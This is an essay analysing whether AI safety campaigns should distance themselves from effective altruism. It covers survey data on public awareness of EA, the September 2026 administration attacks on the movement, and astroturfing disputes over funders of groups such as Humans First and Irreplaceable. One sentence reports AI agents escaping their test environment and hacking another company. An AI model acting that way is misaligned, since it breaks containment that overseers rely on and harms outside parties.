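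Nick Laing replied to MacAskill that the essay paid too little attention to this practical work. GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and campaigners had made impressive progress against factory farming, all without a new big idea. MacAskill answered that EA is supposed to ask whether it is doing the *most* good, and that movements often get stuck on old priorities. He gave the example of environmentalists who oppose nuclear power.

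Sharing the EA name hurts both sides, whichever is right about priorities. According to AFP, a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". An AI campaign that used the name would have to defend work on shrimp welfare, and a shrimp charity that used it would have to defend predictions of human extinction. Each AI campaign run under the EA name also makes it harder for Robinson to persuade people that the movement does anything else.

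### Groups that forget what they are for

Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, wants EA to return openly to public life, and is starting a project to revive its local communities. But he doesn't object to a professional AI safety field that hires people without asking them to take a giving pledge or stop eating meat. He calls it a worthwhile experiment, because a movement can't wait for everyone to adopt its outlook, which will never happen. He complains that after FTX the experiment became "the only lifeboat in a storm". He fears that people who seek influence in order to improve the world will hold on to it but lose sight of that goal.

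He had written about this fear in an earlier post, comparing AI safety groups to young politicians who make one compromise after another until they vote for things they once opposed. A commenter on that post described three ways a group might go wrong. The founder of a hypothetical institute called Harbour Policy might want to stop AI from causing human extinction but talk to officials about jobs and fraud so that they will take her seriously.

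She might never change her mind and still fail, because she waits until the chance to act has gone. There is always another minister to win over before she brings up extinction, and nobody can tell her when to stop building relationships and start using them.

Or her values might change a little at a time. After enough meetings about unemployment, she may sincerely come to think it matters as much as extinction. The same can happen to her institute if she hires well-connected people who don't share her original concern, and the staff who do share it gradually leave. The commenter compared this to a story by the blogger Scott Alexander in which Gandhi takes a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder, and is then slightly more willing to take another.

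The founder's wish for admiration might also draw her away from useful work. Among effective altruists, people earn respect by reducing existential risk, so wanting respect tends to lead people to do it. In government circles, people earn respect with grand launches and opinions on whatever is in the news, so a founder who keeps doing what the people around her admire may turn to those instead. The commenter guessed that this was the most common of the three, but admitted to having no real idea.

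All three are believable, but the evidence that AI safety groups are drifting in this way is mostly anecdotal. Reardon described a retreat held by a former EA group that had taken a neutral name, where three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian. He would once have expected about 70 per cent. He also said that he had fictionalised the account. Besides, the number of vegetarians measures how much a group resembles EA, which is a poor guide to whether its members still want to prevent a catastrophe.

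His other example is more relevant. He had met several people who had finished an AI course run by the training organisation BlueDot and seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. One of the course's introductory readings covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before the dangers he cared about. This could be a sign of drift, but it could also mean that the course now reaches many people who never shared its founders' worries, some of whom forget what they read. Distinguishing between these explanations would require following the same organisations over several years and comparing what they say, fund and achieve. Reardon did not think the field had reached a crisis.

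The EA name also might not prevent drift. People with deep ties to EA helped build Anthropic, and it still dropped what many of them had understood as a promise to pause. Reardon could answer that Anthropic had already distanced itself from the movement by then. But ControlAI does not campaign under EA's name either, and it still talks openly about extinction. Reardon worries about groups that stop saying what they believe, and Harbour Policy could do that even while calling itself an effective altruist group.

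### Telling the truth without carrying the banner

Reardon accepts that a group trying to build a broad alliance may leave EA out of its publicity. He thinks it is a mistake to go further and disparage the movement, because well-informed people will connect the group with EA anyway. Many of AI safety's most distinctive concerns reached the public through effective altruists. The chair of Citizens' Brake, another invented group, calls effective altruists cranks and then warns that AI could kill everyone. A listener who looks up where that warning came from will find that many of the people behind it were effective altruists.

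Reardon was almost as critical of people who dodge the question. After FTX collapsed, many who had happily called themselves effective altruists began to say they were "EA adjacent". One of his examples was Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, who is married to Karnofsky but told an interviewer that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Reardon allowed that the interviewer might have quoted her unfairly. But he thought she would have done better to say that her husband was prominent in EA and describe any involvement of her own, since people who ask such a question usually know part of the answer.

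Reardon attributed the evasiveness to the trauma of seeing the movement rise and fall so quickly, which left effective altruists imagining that everyone was still talking about it when most people had barely heard of it. Some readers offered other explanations. One had given up the label after losing trust in the movement's leaders. Another thought that Anthropic's staff simply disagreed with many effective altruists about whether anyone should be building such powerful AI. A person can sincerely deny being an effective altruist for either reason.

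Reardon's two claims are in some tension. If most people have barely heard of EA, they will not connect it with AI safety, and a campaign that mentions EA may be the first to tell them about the link. His claim about observers fits journalists, officials and political opponents much better than it fits the public.

Opponents, however, have been telling the public about the link. Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of AI regulation attack EA partly to discredit wider anxiety about AI. Not mentioning EA does not protect a group from this. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the campaign group Humans First a front for effective altruists, according to *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a forum post by a conservative who belongs to both Humans First and the EA movement. Its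 author wanted effective altruists to fight back harder. A campaign has less to gain from staying silent about the link if it expects the accusation anyway.

This makes the weaker view attractive, because a group can publish who pays for it, answer questions about its founders truthfully, and still campaign under a name that a churchgoer or trade unionist with no interest in EA would be happy to use. Brookfield Parents on AI already tells reporters about its funder when they ask. On this view, it should also put that information on its website so parents can find it before joining.

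The argument from honesty is that campaigns ask for people's trust, so people deserve to know the facts that would affect whether they give it. A parent might reasonably judge a group's warning about AI companies differently after learning that its main donor owns shares in one. The duty is stronger for campaigns that demand openness from others. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, a political group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. The group had passed at least $5.5 million from donors it would not name to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections.

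Honesty matters inside the movement too. *Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?* describes a "bait and switch" in which people come to EA for its general ideas about doing good, then find that much of the career advice is about AI. It would be no better to attract people with AI safety and then steer them towards EA. If the organisers of an AI policy course hope to make their students effective altruists, they should say so from the start.

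The argument from prudence is that a campaign usually loses more supporters when someone else reveals a connection than when it does so itself. Suppose Brookfield Parents would lose 5 of every 100 supporters by announcing its funder at the start, and 40 of every 100 if a newspaper reported it later. The group would then lose fewer supporters on average by keeping quiet only if the chance of exposure were below one in eight. These numbers are invented, but exposure is close to certain if the foundation publishes its grants. Exposure also harms other campaigns by making their denials harder to believe, even when they are true.

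Prudence alone would still permit a lie that nobody was likely to discover, such as one about a small private donation that left no public record, but honesty rules it out. Neither argument requires a campaigner to announce every belief she holds. Voters don't expect the head of a road safety charity to open her speeches with her views on moral philosophy, but they would want to know if a car manufacturer paid her salary.

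## What the association costs with the public and with political elites

The argument for distance depends on people knowing about effective altruism (EA) and disliking it. In early 2025 hardly any American voters knew about it, and most of those who did liked it. In September 2026, the Trump administration began to describe the movement in hostile terms to people who had not heard of it.

### What Americans know and think of EA

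Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, runs a survey called Pulse on how Americans see charitable giving and EA. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports answers from about 5,600 adults, collected between February and April 2025 and weighted to match the population by age, sex, income, race, education, region and party.

About 12 per cent of adults would pick "effective altruism" from a list as a term they knew, but 8 per cent would pick "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. Because people often say they have heard of things that merely sound familiar, the researchers asked anyone who picked EA and claimed to understand it to explain it in a few words. Under the stricter of two standards, an answer counted only if it clearly mentioned one of the movement's main ideas or somebody associated with it, and was not copied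 from the internet. About 1 per cent of adults met that standard. Under a more generous standard, which allowed vaguer answers, the figure was 1 to 2 per cent, or roughly 3 to 5 million people.

Sam Bankman-Fried was much better known than effective altruism (EA), the movement he embarrassed. One in five adults claimed to have heard of him and 16 per cent claimed to have heard of FTX, although both figures had fallen since the previous summer. About as many people claimed to have heard of William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom as of a made-up name. Most people who remembered the fraud couldn't hold it against AI safety through EA, because they didn't know what EA was. A Netflix series about FTX, *The Altruists*, may remind them of the fraud and make them aware of its connection to EA.

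It is hard to tell how the FTX scandal affected awareness of effective altruism. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* surveyed 6,130 adults in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed, and put awareness at 2.6 per cent on a strict standard and 6.7 per cent on a generous one. Awareness is unlikely to have fallen during two years of headlines about EA's most famous donor, so the lower figures since then are probably due more to changes in how researchers asked the question and marked the answers than to a real decline. The two waves of Pulse are easier to compare. Awareness was about the same in the first wave, for which Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 adults in the summer of 2024, as in 2025.

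Among people who knew what EA was, 65 to 70 per cent had a favourable view of it in 2025 and 20 to 28 per cent an unfavourable one. In *Pulse 2024*, the figures were 51 and 38 per cent for those who met the strict standard. This difference is weak evidence that EA's image is recovering from FTX. Jamie E and Moss found no reliable change, and only 39 people met the standard in 2024. In a group that small, chance alone can easily move a result near 50 per cent by 16 points in either direction.

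FTX still seems to hurt EA's reputation. Among people who met the strict standard in 2025, those who had heard of FTX rated EA 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. Jamie E warned against concluding that news of FTX would turn EA's admirers against it. Some critics may have heard of EA only because of the fraud, and so may never have had a good opinion of it.

Rethink Priorities also asked people who had never heard of EA what they thought of a short description of it. The description mentioned the use of evidence, the comparison of charities and the movement's three big causes, with AI as an example of a long-term risk. Of those asked, 57 per cent liked it, 36 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent disliked it. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats liked it, compared with 50 per cent of Republicans, though only 10 per cent of Republicans disliked it. Approval had fallen slightly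 since 2024, most among Republicans, older people and those with less education.

An opponent would describe the movement differently. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* introduces EA as a "secular cult" that places utility above family, God, country and truth. It then cites Peter Singer's view that newborn babies have a weaker claim to life than self-aware people, and an article by MacAskill and a co-author arguing that killing predators such as lions could reduce animal suffering. If Rethink Priorities had used this description, far more than 7 per cent would presumably have reacted badly. Almost nobody has an opinion of EA yet, so public reaction depends a lot on who describes it to people first.

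Pulse also does not test the same message about AI with and without the EA label. In early 2025 such a test would mostly have measured reactions to an unfamiliar phrase, and a test run after the autumn of 2026 might give quite different results.

National averages are also a poor guide to the people campaigners meet in Washington. Awareness of EA was two to three times as high among men as among women. It rose with income and education, peaked between the ages of 25 and 45, and was higher among people who had attended a leading university. Many congressional aides, technology reporters and AI company staff fit that description. They are the people most likely to have heard of EA and to know about FTX and the attempt to fire Sam Altman. The name probably matters most with this group, but a survey of the general public includes too few of them to show what they think.

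### The attacks of September 2026

The administration was complaining about EA nearly a year before it began to campaign against it. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by EA billionaires. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and had mapped hundreds of groups that warn about AI. Weiss-Blatt estimated that a small circle of donors had spent more than $1 billion on the subject. Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

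The polling is little evidence for this, because China and the United States differ in so many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors fund warnings about extinction. Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors, replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

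Other conservatives objected to the movement on moral and patriotic grounds. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, which appeared before the September attacks, argued that EA's utopia would mean "dissolving America in the name of humanity". Erwin, who works on innovation policy at Americans for Tax Reform, wrote that EA's approach to AI would weaken America and strengthen China.

The quarrel reached a crisis after a summer of alarming news about AI, which Singer recounts in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* ("Trump's mistaken war on effective altruism"). In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that researchers there believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling for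 slower development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, broadly agreed with him.

On Monday 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, describes what Trump's officials did in the same few days. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, with a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks repeated his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". Singer thinks Michael was the first person to suggest publicly that EA lay behind Amodei's essay.

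*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Singer says that Curi and Caputo's outlet, Axios, had obtained a memo by a political adviser to Trump that was circulating inside the White House. The memo was opposition research on EA, like the files campaigns compile on rival candidates. Yáñez-Richards, of the Spanish news agency EFE, reported that it attacked the movement as globalist and cult-like.

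Allies of the administration joined in. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, arguing that in both a small enlightened group restrains everyone else for their own good. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called effective altruism "defective altruism", and the New York Post called it a "wacky cult".

Most of this was aimed at the call for a slowdown. The officials wanted AI development to continue at full speed, and Anthropic had already quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The officials said much less about EA's charity work, such as funding malaria nets. "EA" was useful to them as a single name for opponents who otherwise had little in common, and few voters had any reason to defend it. They used it against Amodei even though he had said he was not part of EA.

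Trump's officials disagreed about AI oversight. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had met almost daily for months with colleagues worried about the lack of safeguards on AI. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump to drop an executive order that would have tightened oversight of new models. Wiles and Bessent later got Trump to sign a weaker version.

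So at least some powerful Republicans were willing to listen to arguments for safeguards while their colleagues attacked effective altruists. A link to effective altruism could still hurt a campaign with this audience, because an official who privately agrees with the campaign may not want to be seen with it if a rival could call it an EA front.

### Who answered

Singer first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He replied that donors had given more than $2.6 billion to charities GiveWell recommends, and that GiveWell estimates these donations will save over 340,000 lives. He thought the memo exaggerated his importance to EA, and that its author had dug up his most controversial opinions without giving his reasons for them or showing that they had influenced the movement.

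Singer also cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with EA. In it, 61 per cent would have spent the movement's resources on relieving present human and animal suffering, while 35 per cent favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Singer acknowledges that concern about AI has grown greatly since. He has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction, but he no longer regards controlling AI as a distant problem.

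This is a good defence of EA's charities, but it would be of little use to an AI safety campaign. A voter who fears that environmentalists or effective altruists want to hold back the American economy won't change her mind because some of them also buy malaria nets. She needs to hear why the risk is real, and a campaigner can explain that without mentioning EA.

The Economist's leader, which Hindustan Times carried, treated the attacks as a sign of the movement's influence. It argued that people who want to beat China to advanced AI find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". The leader credited effective altruists with predicting how fast AI would improve, and noted that many recent accidents resembled scenarios from their old blog posts. But it also warned, as critics had, that a small group in Silicon Valley might come to believe that only its members could be trusted with the technology,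 so campaigners could not present the article to a sceptical senator as an unqualified endorsement.

The Centre for Effective Altruism said little at first. Its media relations manager told readers of the EA Forum that the communications team was taking the situation seriously, and invited them to email. Zachary Robinson, who runs the centre, later told AFP that EA's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misinterpret them, and that the attention was a chance to explain them. He thought the movement was growing again and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October. That attendance shows that the attacks didn't frighten off people who were already interested, but not how they affected everyone else's opinion.

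### Whether this was worse than FTX

Geoffrey Miller, a conservative effective altruist, argued in the comments of *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* that EA was facing "its most serious PR crisis in history". He had already defended the campaign group Humans First against Sacks. He pointed out that the FTX fraud had never led a president and his officials to attack the movement. Now, he wrote, thousands of influential people who had known nothing about EA were calling it un-American, a degenerate cult and a tool of the Chinese Communist Party. He believed tens of millions of Americans had picked up this view.

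Several readers thought Miller was exaggerating. One noted that the slogan came from the account of the Pentagon's research and engineering office, not Hegseth himself, though this is less reassuring given that Hegseth has used the phrase "defective altruism". Another said that FTX was a real scandal because a leading effective altruist had committed a crime, whereas Trump says wild things all the time. Miller replied that the public decides what counts as a scandal. He thought a suburban family in Ohio would find EA's views on national borders, animals and unconventional relationships scandalous even without a fraud.

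They were partly arguing about different kinds of damage. The collapse of FTX gave people who trusted EA a reason to doubt its judgement, and some left. The September attacks mostly reached people who had never heard of the movement and were not going to join it. A donor or recruit who has read EA's books for years is unlikely to abandon the movement over Hegseth's pun. But a Republican congressman who needs his voters' approval may well become more careful about whom he meets.

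Bella Forristal offered the only measurements in the discussion, which were page views of the Wikipedia article on effective altruism. Views rose in September, but by less than during the OpenAI board dispute of 2023 and by much less than after FTX collapsed. Interest had been growing over the longer run but had dropped a lot within the latest 30 days. She called page views an imperfect measure, though the most accurate she knew of.

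Page views are quite good evidence of how many people became curious enough to look something up, and how long their curiosity lasted. They don't show what those readers thought of EA before or after, or whether any of them were Republicans. They also miss everyone who heard about the movement and felt no need to look it up. Miller suspected that this included most of the people the administration had stirred up, and another reader added that X users rarely click on links.

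Visits to EA's Wikipedia article can be a poor measure of how many people saw a story about the movement, because some audiences may be more likely than others to look it up. Suppose that 10 million people see a post calling EA a cult and one in 2,000 visits the article, while 200,000 people read a thoughtful magazine essay about EA and one in 20 does. The post reaches fifty times as many people but produces only 5,000 visits, compared with 10,000 from the essay. These numbers are invented, but a real difference of this kind would make the September attacks look smaller than they were in comparison with FTX, which newspaper readers followed for months. Visits are also hard to compare across years, since some people who would have opened Wikipedia in 2022 may now ask a chatbot.

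None of this shows that Miller was right about the tens of millions. He had followed the argument on X, where it is easy to mistake people who constantly discuss politics for the general public. A new survey could check his claim. If even 20 million adults had learned of EA from the attacks and could say roughly what it was, genuine awareness would have risen from 1 or 2 per cent to about 9 per cent. If they had learned only the insult, they would fail the survey's test of understanding, but more of them would select EA from the list and say they disliked it.

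### Fight back, keep quiet or claim the flag

Miller wanted effective altruists to correct false claims on social media, calmly and in large numbers. He hoped to reach conservative commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dave Rubin, who in his view knew little about EA, had gone along with the attacks for the moment, and might listen. He thought that if two or three of them changed their minds, their audiences might follow, though he did not expect to convert Trump or Sacks.

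Others blamed the movement's weak publicity. A reader called James estimated that the Centre for Effective Altruism had spent $0.8 to $0.9 million, about 4 per cent of its 2025 budget, on communications and marketing. He wanted it to spend 10 to 15 per cent and to take most of the extra money from conferences, which mainly serve existing members. The centre has said that it lacks suitable staff rather than money. Miller suggested hiring experienced publicists who know a little about EA, rather than devoted effective altruists with limited knowledge of publicity.

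Some readers preferred to ignore the attacks. They feared that replying would make an insult look like a serious argument and provoke more insults, and they expected Trump to find another target soon. One thought effective altruists should just keep doing good, which would improve their reputation in the long run. Miller answered that people who had formed a bad opinion of EA in September would still hold it after Trump moved on.

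Staying silent about EA suits some organisations better than others. The Centre for Effective Altruism exists partly to explain EA, so it can't easily leave that to outsiders such as the Pentagon. But if Brookfield Parents on AI, the invented group with an EA funder, regularly defended shrimp welfare and Peter Singer's philosophy, its supporters would come to think of it as an EA group.

Another suggestion was to argue that EA and patriotism are compatible. A forum user called DC wrote a "Declaration of Effective Americanism", which Miller signed, and the reader who recommended it wanted effective altruists to talk more about their love for America. Many no doubt do love it, but EA, as MacAskill defines it, gives equal weight to everyone's wellbeing wherever they live, so a voter who thinks Americans should come first is right to see a disagreement. Someone who cares only about Americans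 still has a strong reason to stop an AI system from killing Americans, so a patriotic case for AI safety is easier to make if the campaign doesn't also have to make one for EA.

Patriotism also does nothing about critics on the left. A reader described threads on Bluesky, a social network popular with liberals, that accused EA of being a cult, serving Elon Musk and big technology companies, and not caring about the poor. Another reader suspected that some effective altruists were quietly pleased to have Trump as an enemy, because it might attract young left-leaning recruits shortly before elections that Republicans were likely to lose. Miller thought this was a very bad strategy for a movement that had spent fifteen years trying to stay out of party politics.

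The discussion gave him some reason to worry. One participant called Trump's movement "basically the antithesis" of everything EA stands for, and wrote that its supporters regard the people who receive malaria nets as subhuman. Miller said remarks like this were why EA had alienated conservatives. If a reporter found such a comment, it could hurt an AI safety campaign that hopes to win Republican votes more than anything in a White House memo.

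### Whether an unpopular ally can help

Allies whom the public dislikes can increase support for a social movement's moderate factions, rather than spreading the dislike to them. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about the animal rights movement and the other about the climate movement.

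Participants read about a moderate group and another faction of the same movement. The moderate group had the same characteristics in every version, while the other faction was sometimes radical. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other faction used radical tactics, such as property damage or violence. Radical aims did not have this effect. The proposed explanation is a contrast effect. A group that collects signatures looks more reasonable next to people who smash windows, so participants identified with the moderate group more.

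The experiments give little support to the idea that EA's bad name could make other AI safety groups look sensible. People who dislike effective altruists object to their ideas, money and influence, not to disruptive tactics. If radical aims alone don't make moderates look better, then longtermism and insect welfare probably won't do much to make a campaign about AI in hospitals look sensible. The findings apply more naturally to disruptive protesters against AI companies, who might make a policy institute with EA funding look moderate by comparison.

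The contrast also depends on the audience seeing two separate groups. Simpson and his colleagues presented the groups as separate, and no senior official was telling participants that both were one organisation with one set of donors. Sacks says the same about AI safety and EA. People who believe him have no moderate group to compare with effective altruists, and a campaign that shares EA's funders and staff will find it hard to persuade them that it is separate.

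## Whether distance is believed: hidden funders and the charge of astroturfing

A campaign can leave effective altruism (EA) out of its name and still have the movement's money or staff behind it. If a journalist finds the connection, the campaign also has to answer the accusation that it deceived people. In 2026 critics accused several AI safety groups of this, usually using the word "astroturf". The term fits some of the groups much better than others.

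### What makes a campaign astroturf

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign as a spontaneous citizens' movement while hiding who organises or pays for it. Most campaigns that last more than a few months have outside money, so outside money alone doesn't prove astroturfing, though critics often treat it as proof. Who pays for a group, who makes its decisions and what it tells the public are separate questions.

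Suppose Brookfield Parents on AI, the invented group whose rent comes from an EA foundation, has 300 members, all parents, who elect a committee and choose their own protests. The foundation doesn't control the group, and the director discloses the funding to anyone who asks, so the group isn't astroturf. If she starts telling reporters that cake sales fund the group, its members are still real parents, but she is deceiving people about the money. If the foundation secretly starts choosing the protests, the group is deceiving its own members too.

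A foundation could also run a campaign with no members and print that fact on every leaflet. The leaflets would be honest, even if they might persuade nobody. The charge of astroturfing therefore depends on whether a group hides a fact that would change how a reasonable person judged its campaign, and neither real members nor a rich funder settles that.

### Humans First

Humans First, which David Sacks called a front for effective altruists, was started by staff of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that researches and campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reported in March 2026 that two CAIS employees, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, had incorporated the group in California some months earlier, and a companion lobbying organisation two months after that. The group called itself a "nonpartisan social movement" for everyday people. Its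 website did not mention the two founders, though it had listed Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, as a co-founder. According to The Dossier, almost everyone on its early Instagram account worked for an organisation close to EA.

Some members of the public did turn up. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) described dozens of New Yorkers meeting in a church hall that March. Allen represented the right, and one organiser was Jeremy Ornstein, who had made his name in the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later Humans First gave up on bipartisanship and relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. It announced that its progressive staff would leave to form their own organisation. Kremer told the Examiner that left and right worked differently and did not share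 a vocabulary.

The Dossier argued that the split proved the group was not a real movement. Members of a real movement would have revolted, it said, so a group that could change sides over a weekend must have been a product in new packaging. But a coalition of Bannon's associates and Sunrise organisers could easily split within weeks for the reasons Kremer gave, and the progressives' departure may have been the revolt. The Dossier's argument is more plausible if it means only that ordinary supporters had little say, since a group with a large voting membership would have found it hard to change so fast.

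The Dossier also reported that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that she did not know who he was, and that he had given nothing to CAIS for several years. Published grant records allow a partial check. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) lists $5.16 million in November 2022. *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023), on the website of Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, Good Ventures, lists $1.43 million in February 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended another $4.03 million in April 2023. Its *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) describes the last of the four grants, $1.87 million in October 2023, as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of running costs.

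The grants add up to about $12.5 million, so The Dossier had the amount right. Kremer was roughly right about the timing. The last grant came two years and seven months before she spoke, a little short of her "several years", and Open Philanthropy estimated that CAIS would spend it by late 2024, about a year before Humans First existed. The February 2023 grant funded a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes, so it could hardly have paid for town halls.

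These records do not rule out EA funding for Humans First. CAIS employed both founders when they set the group up, and the grants had helped to sustain CAIS. Other EA donors may also have contributed. Kremer denied taking money from one billionaire, Moskovitz, and said she was raising funds, but she did not tell the Examiner who the donors were. Publishing a list of them would support her case better than more denials about Moskovitz.

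If The Dossier described its website accurately, the first version of Humans First fits the definition of astroturfing fairly well, because its organisers presented it as a movement of everyday people and did not name their employer. The second version fits less well. Kremer is a well-known activist with views of her own, and she told a reporter who asked about CAIS that the group had separated from it before she joined. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed her group's letter asking the president to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release. Even The Dossier acknowledged that Bannon's doubts about AI might be genuine.

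Other parts of The Dossier's case are poorly supported. It called the group's programme censorship, but testing whether a model can help someone attack a power station has nothing to do with the political opinions the model expresses. It also claimed that the staff were in effect being paid to deliver a message written by left-wing donors, but it presented no evidence of a payment or of a draft from the donors.

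### Irreplaceable

The progressive half of Humans First may have reappeared as Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise and 350.org. The evidence is mainly Ornstein's career. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reported that he was a strategist for Irreplaceable while working for CAIS. The day before the launch, the founder of an AI safety fellowship introduced him to the EA community in a list of new "AI Safety Communicators" and described Irreplaceable as originating from CAIS. That description is more credible coming from a supporter than it would be from an opponent.

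Members of the EA community could therefore learn where Irreplaceable came from before it opened. The students it hoped to recruit would instead have found a home page that says "We are everyday Americans" and calls Irreplaceable a people-powered movement. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, which sets out a campaign for binding federal rules by 2030, contrasts the movement with the AI companies: "They have the money. We have each other". Protos found that the privacy page mentioned an Education Fund and an Action Fund but named no donors.

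Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week, or about $104,000 over a full year, so it must have some money. Protos quoted a sceptic who called this astroturfing, but trade unions and political parties pay organisers too, and people don't usually conclude that their members are fake. Each of Irreplaceable's organisers was to do ordinary campaign work: looking after about a dozen campuses, finding political partners and recruiting people who make online videos.

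Paying protesters would be much more damaging. The Daily Wire's *College Kids Paid To Protest OpenAI’s Sam Altman* reported that flyers at the University of North Carolina offered students $30 and a ready-made sign to demonstrate against Altman. The reporter called the number on the flyer and got no answer. The story does not connect the offer to Irreplaceable or EA, but someone who already believes that EA billionaires hire protesters will probably do so anyway.

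Irreplaceable also has partners that were clearly not set up to support its campaign. On 16 October, four days before a planned national walkout, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 22 partners, including Sunrise, the consumer group Public Citizen and the union National Nurses United. These organisations have their own members and their own reasons for distrusting AI companies. Lending a name to a web page takes little effort, however, and fewer walkouts were listed than organisers had hoped. They had wanted more than 100 colleges to take part, but the page listed 22 sites, 19 of them colleges, and details of every one were still listed as coming soon.

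Irreplaceable is open about what it wants. One of its three main demands is to prevent AI that poses existential risks, and this appears on its home page next to the demands about jobs and public control. A nurse who joins because of staffing levels can see that some of her allies are worried about extinction, but she can't easily see who paid for the campaign at the start. Irreplaceable could fix this with a sentence about CAIS on its home page and a list of its largest donors.

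The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has been more open elsewhere. In a press release about its work with artists and online creators, it stated that it supported Team Human, a campaign in which creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers asked their audiences to sign a call for a global slowdown. The creators took part even though the connection was public. The disclosure would be better still if the creators named CAIS in every video, since few people who watch a science channel read press releases.

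### Public First Action and its opponents

Critics of Public First Action call it a "dark money" group, meaning that it spends on politics without naming its donors. "Astroturf" would be the wrong word, because the group has not posed as a spontaneous citizens' movement. It is a 501(c)(4), a kind of American non-profit that may campaign on issues and need not publish who funds it. It passes money to three super PACs: one nonpartisan, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. A super PAC must publish its donors, but when the donor is a 501(c)(4), voters learn only the non-profit's name.

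Transformer reached its figure of at least $5.5 million in anonymous money by elimination. Public First Action had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections. The group sent $5.5 million to its super PACs, so if it kept to that condition, the money must have come from other donors. The condition achieves less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the group's offices, polling and policy advertisements, the group can spend more of everyone else's money on elections.

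Nobody outside the group can say how many of the anonymous donors are effective altruists. Six people gave directly to the super PACs under their own names, including two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren. Transformer found that others among the six had links to EA or to the Bay Area's AI safety community. The largest of these donors, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 because the industry's political spending worried him. He told Transformer that routing money through a non-profit seemed "pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, but that is an awkward defense of secrecy for a group that demands transparency from AI companies.

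The industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, has been more open. It publishes all its donors, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But Transformer noted limits to this openness. Brockman gives personally, so OpenAI can claim to be staying out of the elections. The search company Perplexity may not spend on elections because it is a government contractor, but a technically separate entity linked to it gave $100,000. Leading the Future funds its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which keeps its other donors secret. Innovation Council Action, which promotes the Trump administration's AI policy, also keeps its donors secret.

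Build American AI has come closer to astroturfing than Public First Action has. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, carried a WIRED investigation into influencers paid by the campaign. Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sport, said in an April video about using AI to stay organised that it was important to keep building AI in the United States. Uche Madson told her 412,000 followers that America should invest in AI to lead in innovation and jobs. Both women marked their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser, so their followers could not tell that the money came from an industry-backed political campaign.

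Voters who learn about the hidden funders on both sides may decide that everyone in AI politics hides something. That would hurt the side asking for more oversight, because its case depends on people trusting someone other than the AI companies.

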